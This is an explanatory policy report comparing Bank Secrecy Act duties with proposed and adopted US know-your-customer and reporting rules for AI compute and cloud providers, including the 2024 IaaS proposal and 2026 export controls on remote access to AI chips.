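# Which AI compute and cloud providers should keep and report customer records as banks do

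## What bank-style duties are and who supplies AI compute

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to check who its customers are before or while it serves them. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended, American banks must follow such rules, keep records, and send certain reports to the government. Since 2021 the United States has proposed or adopted comparable duties for businesses that rent out AI compute, the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Each measure has defined the covered businesses differently.

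In 2023, US cloud companies had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI compute, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), and there was almost no requirement to tell the government about large rentals of AI chips. The rules now depend a good deal on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published a rule on "remote access" to AI chips. The term generally means using the power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips themselves, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center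 will give a company from China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. BIS expects suppliers to hold records of the data center's own customer checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The control does not cover a company from Ohio that rents the same chips for its own use.

### Four duties

People who talk about making cloud companies "act like banks" often conflate four duties that banking law treats as separate. A restaurant owner who banks under her own name could encounter all four within a year.

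Before a customer can open a personal account, the bank must obtain their name, date of birth, address and an identification number. It then verifies this information, often by checking a driver's license. These minimum steps appear in *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The bank must reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. For a company's account, the bank can rely on papers such as articles of incorporation, which prove that the company exists. Those papers don't prove who the beneficial owners are, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company, so Egan and Heim list identifying them as a further obligation on financial institutions.

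A few weeks later she wires $4,000 to a supplier of ovens. No one reports the transfer, but the bank must keep her name and address, the amount, the date and the identity of the receiving bank, because the eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks* covers transfers of $3,000 or more. The bank must also be able to find the record by searching for her name. Banks keep such records for five years, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, in the examiners' manual of the FFIEC, the council through which federal bank regulators coordinate their examinations.

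After a street festival, she deposits $12,000 in cash. This time the bank does tell the government, because the eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* requires a report of each cash transaction above $10,000. The amount alone triggers the report, which doesn't imply that she did anything wrong.

Suppose that the next month she deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each deposit is below the reporting threshold, but the pattern looks like an attempt to avoid a report, which is a crime called structuring. Here the bank has to use judgment. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires it to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when transactions totaling at least $5,000 give it reason to suspect illegal funds or evasion of the reporting rules, or when they have "no business or apparent lawful purpose" and the bank knows of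 no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file, and it may not tell her that it has filed.

A law can impose any of these duties without the others. The November 2026 rule relies mainly on customer checks and the records that prove them. Its routine reporting is much narrower. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new license requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for recipients with US headquarters that report monthly. These monthly reports resemble a bank's routine reports of large cash deposits more than its reports of suspicious activity. So a business may have to keep customer records but not report, or the reverse.

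### From the chip owner to the developer

Tern Labs, a hypothetical start-up, wants to train a translation model. It needs 4,000 AI chips for sixty days and cannot afford to buy them.

The chips Tern uses belong to a leasing company, which financed them. They are in a building owned by a data-center landlord, which provides floor space, power and cooling. A cloud company leases the chips, rents the space, runs the machines and sells access to them as Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), meaning basic computing resources on which customers run software they choose. Tern buys from a reseller instead, at a better price. The reseller bought capacity in bulk and sells it through an online marketplace. Four businesses are now involved in Tern's training run, but only the reseller needs to have Tern's name. The cloud company's records list the reseller as the customer. This is presumably why the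 checks Egan and Heim suggest for compute providers include looking into sublessors.

Once the model works, Tern sells access to it over the internet, which makes Tern a model host. Its customers send in a text and get a translation back, without ever renting a chip. Some years later, Tern has enough money to buy its own chips and trains its next model on them. It no longer has a compute provider, so under a duty that applies only to "customers" there is nobody to identify.

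In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how compute providers could help regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) count the last of these cases as compute provision. They think a large technology company should not escape oversight by calling its use internal. They exclude services that offer ready-made models, as Tern did in its middle period. Real companies are harder to classify because they can play several roles at once. Some AI developers run their own data centers, and others have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud provider.

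Each business's place in the supply chain largely determines what it can see. In the table, a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

| Business | Identity | Payment | Chip-hours | Type of workload | Content (code, data, text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner that leases out | Its lessee only | Lease payments | Not unless the lease provides for it | No | No |
| Data-center landlord | Its tenant only | Rent and power | No, only power use | A hint at most | No |
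| IaaS cloud | Its direct customer | Yes | Yes | Often, by inference | Normally no |
| Reseller or marketplace | Its own buyers | Yes | Yes | Depends on its access to the machines | Normally no |
| Model host | Account holders | Yes | Its own; for customers, the amount of text or other output | Yes, it runs the model | Yes, in passing |
| Developer with own chips | Itself | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

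The IaaS row has the firmest evidence. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed commercial ones. Providers collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, but customers can fake much of this. Providers' records of which machines a customer used, and for how long, are far more reliable, because providers need them for billing and customers can hardly alter them.

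A provider can learn something about the type of workload without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues expected the training of a leading model in 2024 to involve tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant use, regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic with the outside internet. In one experiment they cite, a program trained on data from more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower with real customers, because researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Real customers' jobs are more varied, and some customers will disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means a report to a regulator.

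The landlord's row is marked "a hint" instead of "no" because other researchers have classified computing jobs by their power draw alone. A meter that serves a whole building of tenants would provide much less information than the measurements in those experiments.

Cloud companies typically design their services so that they cannot retain or inspect a customer's code and data. "Confidential computing", which uses sealed areas inside a chip, might one day let a customer prove a single fact, such as which data it trained on, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues still considered this use unproven in commercial service.

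### Operations and total processing performance

A bank threshold is a number of dollars. Compute thresholds come in two units that measure different things.

An operation is a single calculation, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. The total number of operations measures how much computing went into a job, and operations per second measure how fast the hardware can go. The difference is that between the distance on a car's odometer and its top speed. A provider can get from its billing records to an estimate of the total:

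total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilization

Utilization is the share of their theoretical peak performance that the chips reach in practice. If the provider leaves it out of the calculation, the result is an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the BIS measure of a chip, and it belongs with the speeds. It adjusts for the fact that a chip gets through more calculations per second on short numbers than on long ones:

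TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, at peak) × (length of the numbers in bits)

The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of each chip's TPP, according to the copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade rules. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip therefore has a TPP of roughly 16,000, or 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

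If Tern's 4,000 chips are H100s, their aggregate TPP is about 64 million. If Tern's parent company had its headquarters in Shanghai, the rental would be more than five times the new threshold. At 34% utilization, the figure that Heim and colleagues use, sixty days of work would come to about 7 × 10^24 operations. That is about a fourteenth of the 10^26 reporting threshold for training runs set by a 2023 executive order, since revoked.

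Conversions between operations and chip counts are rough. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second per chip, the formula gives about 38,000. Anyone setting a legal threshold based on chip counts has to choose which peak figure to use.

A developer could also avoid a reporting threshold based on total compute by splitting its training between providers, much as the restaurant owner split cash into three deposits. It could train for a month with one provider, then move the half-trained model to a second and continue there, so that neither sees a reportable total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate operations per second as well. A customer that rents enough chips to reach the threshold quickly would then stand out even if it left before reaching it.

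### How far the comparison with banks holds

People who propose know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute point to two similarities between cloud providers and banks. First, large-scale compute passes through a small number of suppliers, as payments pass through banks, and Heim and colleagues note that far fewer providers can support the most advanced AI than there are banks. Second, a cloud company knows how many chip-hours a customer used without reading the customer's code, just as a bank knows the size of a transfer without knowing what the money bought. Egan and Heim emphasize the second similarity because it would let a provider apply a threshold using data it already has.

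The comparison with banks is weaker for identifying suspicious activity. A bank can judge a transaction by what it sees, such as the amount, the people at either end and the customer's habits, and it can measure amounts in dollars. A compute provider can count chip-hours just as easily, but an hour spent on a translation model can look much like an hour spent on a model that writes malicious software. Providers can still use some of the bank's method. Egan and Heim suggest watching for use that departs from the stated purpose, such as signs of training under a contract for running a finished model, though the mismatch might have an innocent cause. There is much less agreement on what else should make a workload suspicious than on what makes a cash transaction suspicious.

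Compute providers also lack a supervisor like the one banks have. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, receives banks' reports, and it or its delegates examine the banks for compliance. Its 2024 budget was $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to build up a comparable capacity for compute, and banking history suggests that this capacity matters. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

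## The Bank Secrecy Act and its growing list of covered businesses

The Bank Secrecy Act applies to "financial institutions", a term that covers much more than banks. Congress defined it in section 5312(a)(2) of title 31 of the US Code, *Definitions and application*, with a list of 26 entries. The list includes banks, stockbrokers and insurance companies, but also pawnbrokers, travel agencies, telegraph companies, casinos, car dealers and the Postal Service. It does not include businesses that sell computing power.

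The last two entries are catch-all clauses that let the Secretary of the Treasury add businesses Congress did not name. Under clause (Y), the Secretary can cover a business by determining, through regulation, that its activity is "similar to, related to, or a substitute for" something a listed business is authorized to do. Under clause (Z), the Secretary can designate any other business whose "cash transactions have a high degree of usefulness" in criminal, tax or regulatory matters. Congress added clause (Z) in 1988, and clause (Y) is older.

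In practice, a listed business has few duties until FinCEN writes rules for its type of business. The definition of a financial institution in the eCFR's *General definitions* is shorter than the list in the Act, and omits travel agencies, car dealers and pawnbrokers. According to FinCEN (2026), eleven kinds of institution must run an anti-money-laundering program, which consists of internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. Car dealers don't have to run one, but they must report cash payments above $10,000 under a separate provision for ordinary businesses. A cloud company that accepted a cash payment that large for use of its chips would have to do the same.

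| Business | On the Act's list? | Must it run an anti-money-laundering program? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, money transmitter | Yes | Yes |
| Travel agency, car dealer, pawnbroker | Yes | No |
| Antiquities dealer | Only when Treasury's final rules take effect | No |
| Investment adviser | Not by name; Treasury added it by regulation | From January 1, 2028 |
| Stablecoin issuer | Not by name; a 2025 law gives it the same status | Yes, if it is a money transmitter; its own rules are still proposals |
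| Compute provider | No | No |

### Reports, records and penalties

The Act's cash-reporting provision covers transactions in coins and paper money, plus any other monetary instruments Treasury adds. Congress let Treasury set the dollar amount, which has been $10,000 since 1972, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Since 1987, institutions have also had to combine the cash transactions they know one person made in a day, so two $6,000 deposits trigger a report.

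In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million SARs, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They came from about 335,000 financial institutions and other filers.

For each transfer of $3,000 or more, a bank must keep a record and, under the travel rule, send the customer's name, address and account number along with the payment. Without this rule, a bank in the middle of a chain would know only which bank the money had just come from. The compute trade has no equivalent, so the reseller doesn't pass on Tern's name. In 2020, FinCEN proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that cross the US border and applying the requirements to cryptocurrency. It withdrew the plan on November 6, 2026 (Keely 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

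The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 amended the Bank Secrecy Act and also gave investigators a way to question many institutions at once. Under section 314(a), an agency with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism sends FinCEN a name, and FinCEN asks institutions whether they hold an account for it. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025 and received 64,259 positive responses. Section 314(b) lets institutions share information with each other about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 have registered to do so. Two banks can therefore discover that one customer is splitting cash between them. Compute providers have no such channel under the Act, so they would have more trouble discovering that a developer had split a training run between them.

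Identity check requirements vary by type of business. Banks, stockbrokers, mutual funds and futures brokers must have a customer identification program, with written procedures for verifying each new customer's identity. Money transmitters have no such general duty. They must check identity only for certain transactions, such as transfers over $3,000 or cash over $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Know Your Stablecoin Customer* (2026).

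Rules on beneficial owners apply to a similar short list. When a company opens an account, a bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who controls it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can normally take the customer's word that they are the owners. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) describes this distinction and a proposal of November 17, 2026, to spare banks from repeating the check for each new account. The distinction matters for compute because export controls on Chinese-owned companies depend on ownership. A provider that copied the banks' procedure exactly could verify a front man's passport without learning that the customer has a parent company in Shanghai.

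FinCEN can impose penalties itself, but it leaves most examinations to other agencies. Bank regulators examine banks, and the Internal Revenue Service examines money transmitters and most other covered businesses that have no financial regulator. FinCEN's civil penalties totaled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it from TD Bank.

FinCEN can also use covered institutions against a foreign target. Section 311 of the 2001 law allows it to declare a foreign bank, a country or a type of transaction a "primary money laundering concern". It can then order US institutions to keep extra records on dealings with the target, or forbid them to maintain accounts through which the target can reach the dollar system. In October 2025 it used this power to cut off the Cambodian financial company Huione Group. Such orders are effective because most dollar payments pass through American financial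 institutions, which must comply. The orders do not bind American cloud companies, which could go on renting servers to Huione if sanctions law allowed it.

### Growth, delay and retreat

FinCEN made its largest addition to the list by describing an activity rather than an industry. Its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1999) put check cashers, currency dealers, money transmitters and similar firms into one category, "money services businesses", and required them to register. FinCEN later said it created the term for non-bank firms without a federal regulator of their own. *Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Definitions and Other Regulations* (2011) set the current definitions. A money transmitter is a person who accepts currency, funds or "other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and transmits it to another person or place "by any means". A firm anywhere in the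 world can qualify if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States.

This wording let FinCEN apply the Act to cryptocurrency without waiting for Congress. In 2013 guidance, it concluded that businesses that exchange virtual currency could be money transmitters, while people who merely spend it were not. Under its May 2019 guidance, a company that holds customers' coins and sends them on request is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies software for customers to hold their own coins is not. FinCEN likewise applied the Act to firms that run services to hide the origin of coins, but not to those that only write the software. In 2021 Congress added "value that substitutes for currency" to the Act itself.

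The newest addition is stablecoin issuers, which issue digital tokens that they promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires regulators to treat permitted issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. In April 2026, Treasury proposed the main rules to carry this out in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). The proposal would move issuers from the money services category into one of their own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*.

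Under the proposal, an issuer's duties toward customers would generally cover only the "primary market", the people who deal directly with the issuer. Someone who buys the same token on an exchange would not be the issuer's customer. A rule for compute would raise the question of whether people who buy from a cloud company's resellers are the cloud company's customers. In June 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators proposed that issuers also run customer identification programs like those of banks. None of these anti-money-laundering rules was final on November 5, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026), although the law was by then more than fifteen months old.

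In 2024, FinCEN issued a final rule that added investment advisers, who manage other people's money for a fee, under clause (Y), reasoning that their work resembles that of institutions already on the list. It has since postponed the rule to January 1, 2028. Congress voted in January 2021 to add antiquities dealers and gave Treasury 360 days to propose rules, but the addition takes effect only with the final rules. The edition of the Code that the government published in February 2026 still showed it as pending.

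A related law, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, required most small US companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FinCEN suspended the duty for American companies in March 2025 and ended it in August 2026, and it will delete what Americans have already reported, according to Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026). The law firm sees a possible gap because a foreign business can avoid reporting by forming a US company. The same method would work on a cloud company that checked only where its customers were incorporated, and FinCEN's database could not help the cloud company find the real owner.

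### The exclusion for network services

Suppose a payment app runs on rented cloud servers. The app accepts $200 from one user and sends it to another, so its operator is a money transmitter. The cloud company's machines store the balances and run the transfer code, and payments would stop without them, so one might expect the cloud company to share some of the operator's duties.

A cloud company that rents machines to a money transmitter is not itself a money transmitter. It receives a monthly fee for its machines and never accepts the money being transmitted, so it does not meet the basic definition. The regulation also expressly excludes a person that only "provides the delivery, communication, or network access services used by a money transmitter". This exclusion is in 31 CFR 1010.100(ff)(5)(ii)(A), beside others for payment processors, clearing systems and armored cars.

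The text of the exclusion doesn't mention computing or storage, so it isn't obvious that it fits a modern cloud company, but FinCEN has applied it to rented computers. In 2014 a company asked about machines it had built to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning new coins by doing computing work. It rented the machines out for 24 hours to 30 days at a time. The customers kept everything they mined, and the company had no access to their digital wallets. FinCEN replied in *Application of Money Services Business regulations to the rental of computer systems* (2014) that renting computers to third parties "is not an activity covered by FinCEN regulations". It added that the company would be exempt even if its customers used the coins to fund a currency-exchange business, which would make the customers money transmitters.

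Apart from the mining, those rentals closely resemble Tern's sixty-day rental of AI chips. FinCEN based its answer on the facts in the company's letter and reserved the right to change it if those facts changed. Still, the ruling is FinCEN's clearest statement that selling computing power is outside the current rules.

Because the exclusion includes the word "only," a cloud company that also began to move its customers' money would be a money transmitter. The exclusion for armored cars is similarly limited to companies that carry cash from a person to that same person at another location. In January 2025 FinCEN penalized Brink's Global Services USA, part of the Brink's armored-car business, as a money services business.

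A compute marketplace is a closer case, because if it collects rent from Tern and passes most of it to the owners of the chips, it accepts funds from one person and sends them to another. The law probably still doesn't cover it, since a further exclusion applies to firms that move money only as an integral part of selling some other service. Even if the law did cover it, its duties would concern the payments. It would have to watch for signs that Tern was laundering money, which has little to do with what Tern was training.

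### Whether Treasury could add compute providers by itself

Clause (Z) is easier to rule out. It depends on how useful a business's cash transactions are, and companies pay for large amounts of computing by card or bank transfer. A few small providers may accept cryptocurrency, but Treasury would have trouble calling that cash. It would therefore have hardly any transactions on which to base the designation.

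Clause (Y) gives Treasury a broader basis because it doesn't mention cash and the words "related to" are broad. Telegraph companies are on the list, and Treasury could argue that cloud companies are their successors because they carry and process other people's data. It could also point out that a cloud company's activity need only resemble something a listed business is "authorized" to do. Federal banking rules have allowed national banks to sell spare electronic capacity that they acquired for their banking business, so on a literal reading, renting out computers is similar to something a bank may do.

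A court would probably reject this argument. Most businesses on the list handle money or deal in goods that hold value and are easy to resell. Telegraph companies fit because they wired money as well as messages. If "related to" had no such limit, Treasury could add the electric utility that powers a bank, and Congress would not have needed to list anything. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court has also required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic importance, and supervising the cloud industry might well count as one.

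FinCEN's past conduct would also weaken its position. It would have to explain why an activity it placed outside its rules in 2014 had become similar to banking. Its use of clause (Y) for investment advisers would be a poor precedent, since advisers handle clients' money. Lawmakers amended the statute to cover antiquities, even though antiquities are closer to jewels, which the statute already covered, than AI chips are to bank deposits.

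If the designation survived anyway, Treasury could require identity checks when customers opened accounts, because its power to do so covers financial institutions in general. The reporting requirements would be harder to adapt. Cash reports would yield almost nothing. Treasury can demand suspicious activity reports on any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law, but training a powerful model is usually legal, even if the result is dangerous. A provider could report a customer who paid with a stolen card or appeared to be evading export controls, but it would have no clear basis for reporting one merely for using 10,000 chips for three months.

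Treasury would need a new statute to build a lasting system on the Bank Secrecy Act. Adding "compute provider" to the Act's list of businesses would settle only who is covered. Congress would also have to write a reporting duty that depends on the quantity or use of computing, because the Act's existing triggers are about money.

### How much use investigators make of the reports

Annual SAR filings rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. A report has value only if somebody uses it, and the evidence on use is mixed, though supporters of bank-style duties often treat volume as a sign of success.

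GAO found that institutions filed roughly 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies accessed less than 3% of these reports during 2023, through either FinCEN's search system or their own. Over the decade, they opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's system. GAO estimated that adjusting the reporting threshold for inflation would have cut the number filed each year since 2014 by at least 90%. It recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

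These percentages somewhat understate the value of the reports. Investigators cannot know in advance which reports they will need, and a reporting rule may deter people who never appear in the data. GAO also left intelligence agencies out of its study, and they would probably be among the main readers of compute providers' reports about foreign AI developers.

No comparable official figure shows what share of SARs investigators open. The available numbers suggest that a SAR is more useful than a cash report. IRS criminal investigators made an average of more than 2.2 million searches a year against SARs in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, and about 866,000 against cash reports (IRS, 2026). Since institutions file more than four times as many cash reports as SARs, investigators made roughly eleven times as many searches per SAR as per cash report. According to FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025, about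 one in ten of the cases these investigators opened began with a SAR, and about one in a hundred with a cash report.

The FBI's figures are a looser measure because they count any case where a SAR or cash report exists on someone under investigation, even if that person came to the FBI's attention in another way. By this measure, 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime had a link to a report, compared with 15.1% for international terrorism. About 20,000 SARs, or some 0.4% of the year's filings, named subjects in the five FBI programs in the review. Other agencies also use SARs, so the total share in use is higher, but nobody has published it.

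FinCEN also surveys the people who search its database. Of the roughly 1,400 who answered, 91% called the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results. The survey also presumably misses officials who stopped using the database because they found the reports useless.

Compute providers could easily report every rental above a certain number of chips, but those reports would resemble the cash reports that investigators mostly leave unopened. Investigators get more from suspicious activity reports (SARs), which require the kind of judgment that compute providers would find hardest.

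FinCEN has been trying to move banks away from high-volume reporting. In a September 2020 notice, it asked the public whether it should define an effective program partly by whether the program gives the government information with "a high degree of usefulness". Many of the 111 comments supported the general aim, but concern about extra work was widespread, and some commenters complained that examiners' demands were unclear or inconsistent. A 2024 proposal would have required each institution to base its program on a formal assessment of its own risks. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed another version, which aims at "more effective outcomes" for institutions and investigators and would give FinCEN a larger role in supervising programs alongside the bank regulators. It took comments until June 9.

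## The 2024 proposal for cloud customer identification

The first US plan to require identity checks at cloud companies relied on the president's emergency powers instead of the Bank Secrecy Act. Its original aim was to catch hackers, and it was extended to cover AI almost three years later.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers of Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records on them. Foreign attackers were renting American servers to steal data or spy, then moving to others before investigators could get records from the first provider. Foreign resellers made this easier because they could sell American capacity to people whose names the American provider never learned.

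The order's main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. Once a president has declared a national emergency, IEEPA lets the government regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. President Obama had declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015. The plan focused on foreign customers because there is usually no foreign interest to regulate when an American-owned company in Ohio rents a server.

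Commerce missed the deadline by about two and a half years. It asked for general comments in September 2021, received 21, and had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(c) of that order required Commerce to propose that US providers report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Providers would also have to stop supplying foreign resellers that failed to pass on such reports. Section 4.2(d) extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. Commerce addressed both orders in a single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, 2024.

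### Software "that is not predefined"

Commerce took its definition of IaaS almost word for word from Trump's order. It covers products that give customers processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which they can run software "that is not predefined". A start-up that rents a server and installs its own translation model is therefore using IaaS. An office that logs in to a payroll website is not, because the vendor chose the software. The definition includes free trials, and it applies whether the customer gets a whole machine or part of one and whether or not the provider helps to manage it.

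The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a student's five-dollar-a-month server as well as 4,000 AI chips. This makes sense for a rule about hackers, since an attacker may need only one cheap machine. It also means that the identity checks were not specific to AI compute.

In its commentary, Commerce read the definition much more broadly, to include every service in which a customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware that the customer doesn't control. It gave as examples content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, proxy services, which relay traffic and so hide its origin, and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the number that computers use. Attackers do use such services, especially proxies. But a customer who looks up a web address doesn't install any software, so it is hard to see how this example meets the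 "not predefined" condition. If access to someone else's hardware were enough, the payroll website would also qualify.

In 2021 some commenters asked Commerce to leave out Platform as a Service, which supplies tools for building applications, and Software as a Service, which supplies finished ones. Others wanted the broadest reading. Commerce replied only that it had considered all relevant comments. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, called the definition "intentionally expansive". A court would probably give more weight to the regulation's own words than to the commentary. That would have helped a provider whose customers can't run their own software. A model host that only takes in text and returns text could have argued on that basis that the rule didn't cover it, but a host that lets customers upload their own code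 would have had more trouble doing so.

Commerce excluded companies that register domain names because they sell names rather than processing, storage or networks. The definition did not give American police the easier access to registrars' customer data that many commenters had wanted in 2021. Those commenters said the European Union's privacy law had made access difficult.

The proposal also did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Only a "United States person" could be a covered provider, and Commerce agreed with commenters that reaching subsidiaries abroad would go beyond Trump's order. The term did include a US company's foreign branches, so an American cloud company would have had full duties for sales through a Frankfurt branch but none for sales through a German subsidiary. Commerce did not settle whether a subsidiary selling its parent's capacity would have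 counted as a foreign reseller.

The proposal would have treated American resellers of any size as providers, so both the cloud company and the reseller in the Tern Labs case would have been covered. The reseller could have saved work by agreeing with the cloud company to adopt its identification program.

### Checks on customers and their owners

The proposal would have required every covered provider to have a written customer identification program (CIP), a term Commerce borrowed from banking. According to the commentary, providers would collect at least each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses they connect from, but the proposed regulation itself would require these details only for foreign customers and foreign owners. For everyone else, providers would collect whatever they need to determine who is foreign. The practical difference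 is small, because a provider can't know that a customer is foreign before asking.

The provider would then have had to verify foreign customers before opening an account, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were, which is the standard banks use. It could have checked documents, used other methods or combined the two, and it would have needed a plan for customers it couldn't verify, such as refusing the account or watching it more closely.

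According to the commentary, providers would not have had to verify American customers. The regulation is less clear, because it releases an account from the remaining duties if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. On a strict reading, providers would have had to verify Americans too.

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as any individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. Suppose Tern is a Delaware company and a co-founder who lives in Lisbon owns 30% of it. Its reseller would have had to verify her identity, which would have made it harder to escape the rule by forming a US company. But only individuals could be beneficial owners, and a large listed company in Shanghai may have no single shareholder with 25%. A cloud provider serving its American subsidiary would have had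 to work out who exercised substantial control, a phrase on which Commerce was still seeking comments. The rule also depended more on location than nationality, so a Chinese citizen living in California would have counted as a US person.

| | Bank | US cloud provider under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum data | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Name, address, means of payment, email, telephone, IP addresses |
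| Whose identity it verifies | New customers | Foreign customers and foreign owners |
| Owners it identifies | Owners of 25% or more, and one person in control | Owners of 25% or more, and anyone with substantial control |
| How long it keeps records | Five years | Two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Routine reports | Cash transactions above $10,000 | Yearly certification; large training runs by foreign customers |
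| Suspicious activity reports | Yes | No general duty |

Trump's order had listed national identification numbers among the data to collect. Commerce dropped them after public comments persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome and unnecessary. It didn't propose a general duty to report suspicious customers, but it asked whether providers should report "red flags" to it, meaning signs of possible malicious activity.

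The proposal would have left identity records with the provider, which would have had to keep them from third parties and from employees who didn't need them. Investigators with a legal demand could have obtained a customer's name, a payment trail and a log of when and from where the customer had connected. Each year the provider would have sent Commerce a certification about its program that described its methods for verifying customers and detecting attacks, gave its total number of customers and listed all its foreign resellers. The certification would also have given the number of foreign accounts the provider had failed to verify and the date on which it would shut off each one. Commerce could have required the provider to hand over its written program within ten days, carried out its own assessment or requested an audit.

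IEEPA set the penalties. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### Foreign resellers and large training runs

Commerce planned to reach foreign resellers through their American suppliers. A US provider could have sold only to foreign resellers whose identification programs met the same standard, and it would have certified each program to Commerce every year. A provider with evidence that a reseller wasn't checking its customers, or wasn't trying in good faith to prevent abuse, would have had to start closing the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

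A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction by or on behalf of a foreign person if it had "knowledge" that the transaction could result in the training of a covered model. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't have protected itself by deliberately not looking. Foreign resellers would have had 15 days to tell their American supplier, which would have had to tell Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

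In one of Commerce's examples, a US company that invests in a foreign start-up by giving it cloud credits must report if it has reason to believe that the start-up will use them to train a covered model. In another, a US company that trains such a model for a foreign client, on machines in a third company's building, must also report, but the building's owner need not.

The proposal doesn't set a numerical threshold for which models are covered. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions, which it said might include an amount of computation, in separate notices that it could update as the technology changed. Providers therefore had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how often it would apply.

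Providers would also not have known much of what the report required. A provider could estimate the operations used from its billing records, but the report also had to describe how the customer protected its trained model from theft, and any breaches in the past four years that had exposed the model or its source code. A company that rents out machines normally doesn't know these things. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from technology trade associations, made this objection and suggested limiting the reports to countries of concern. Commerce had estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems possible only if the customer had already supplied this information.

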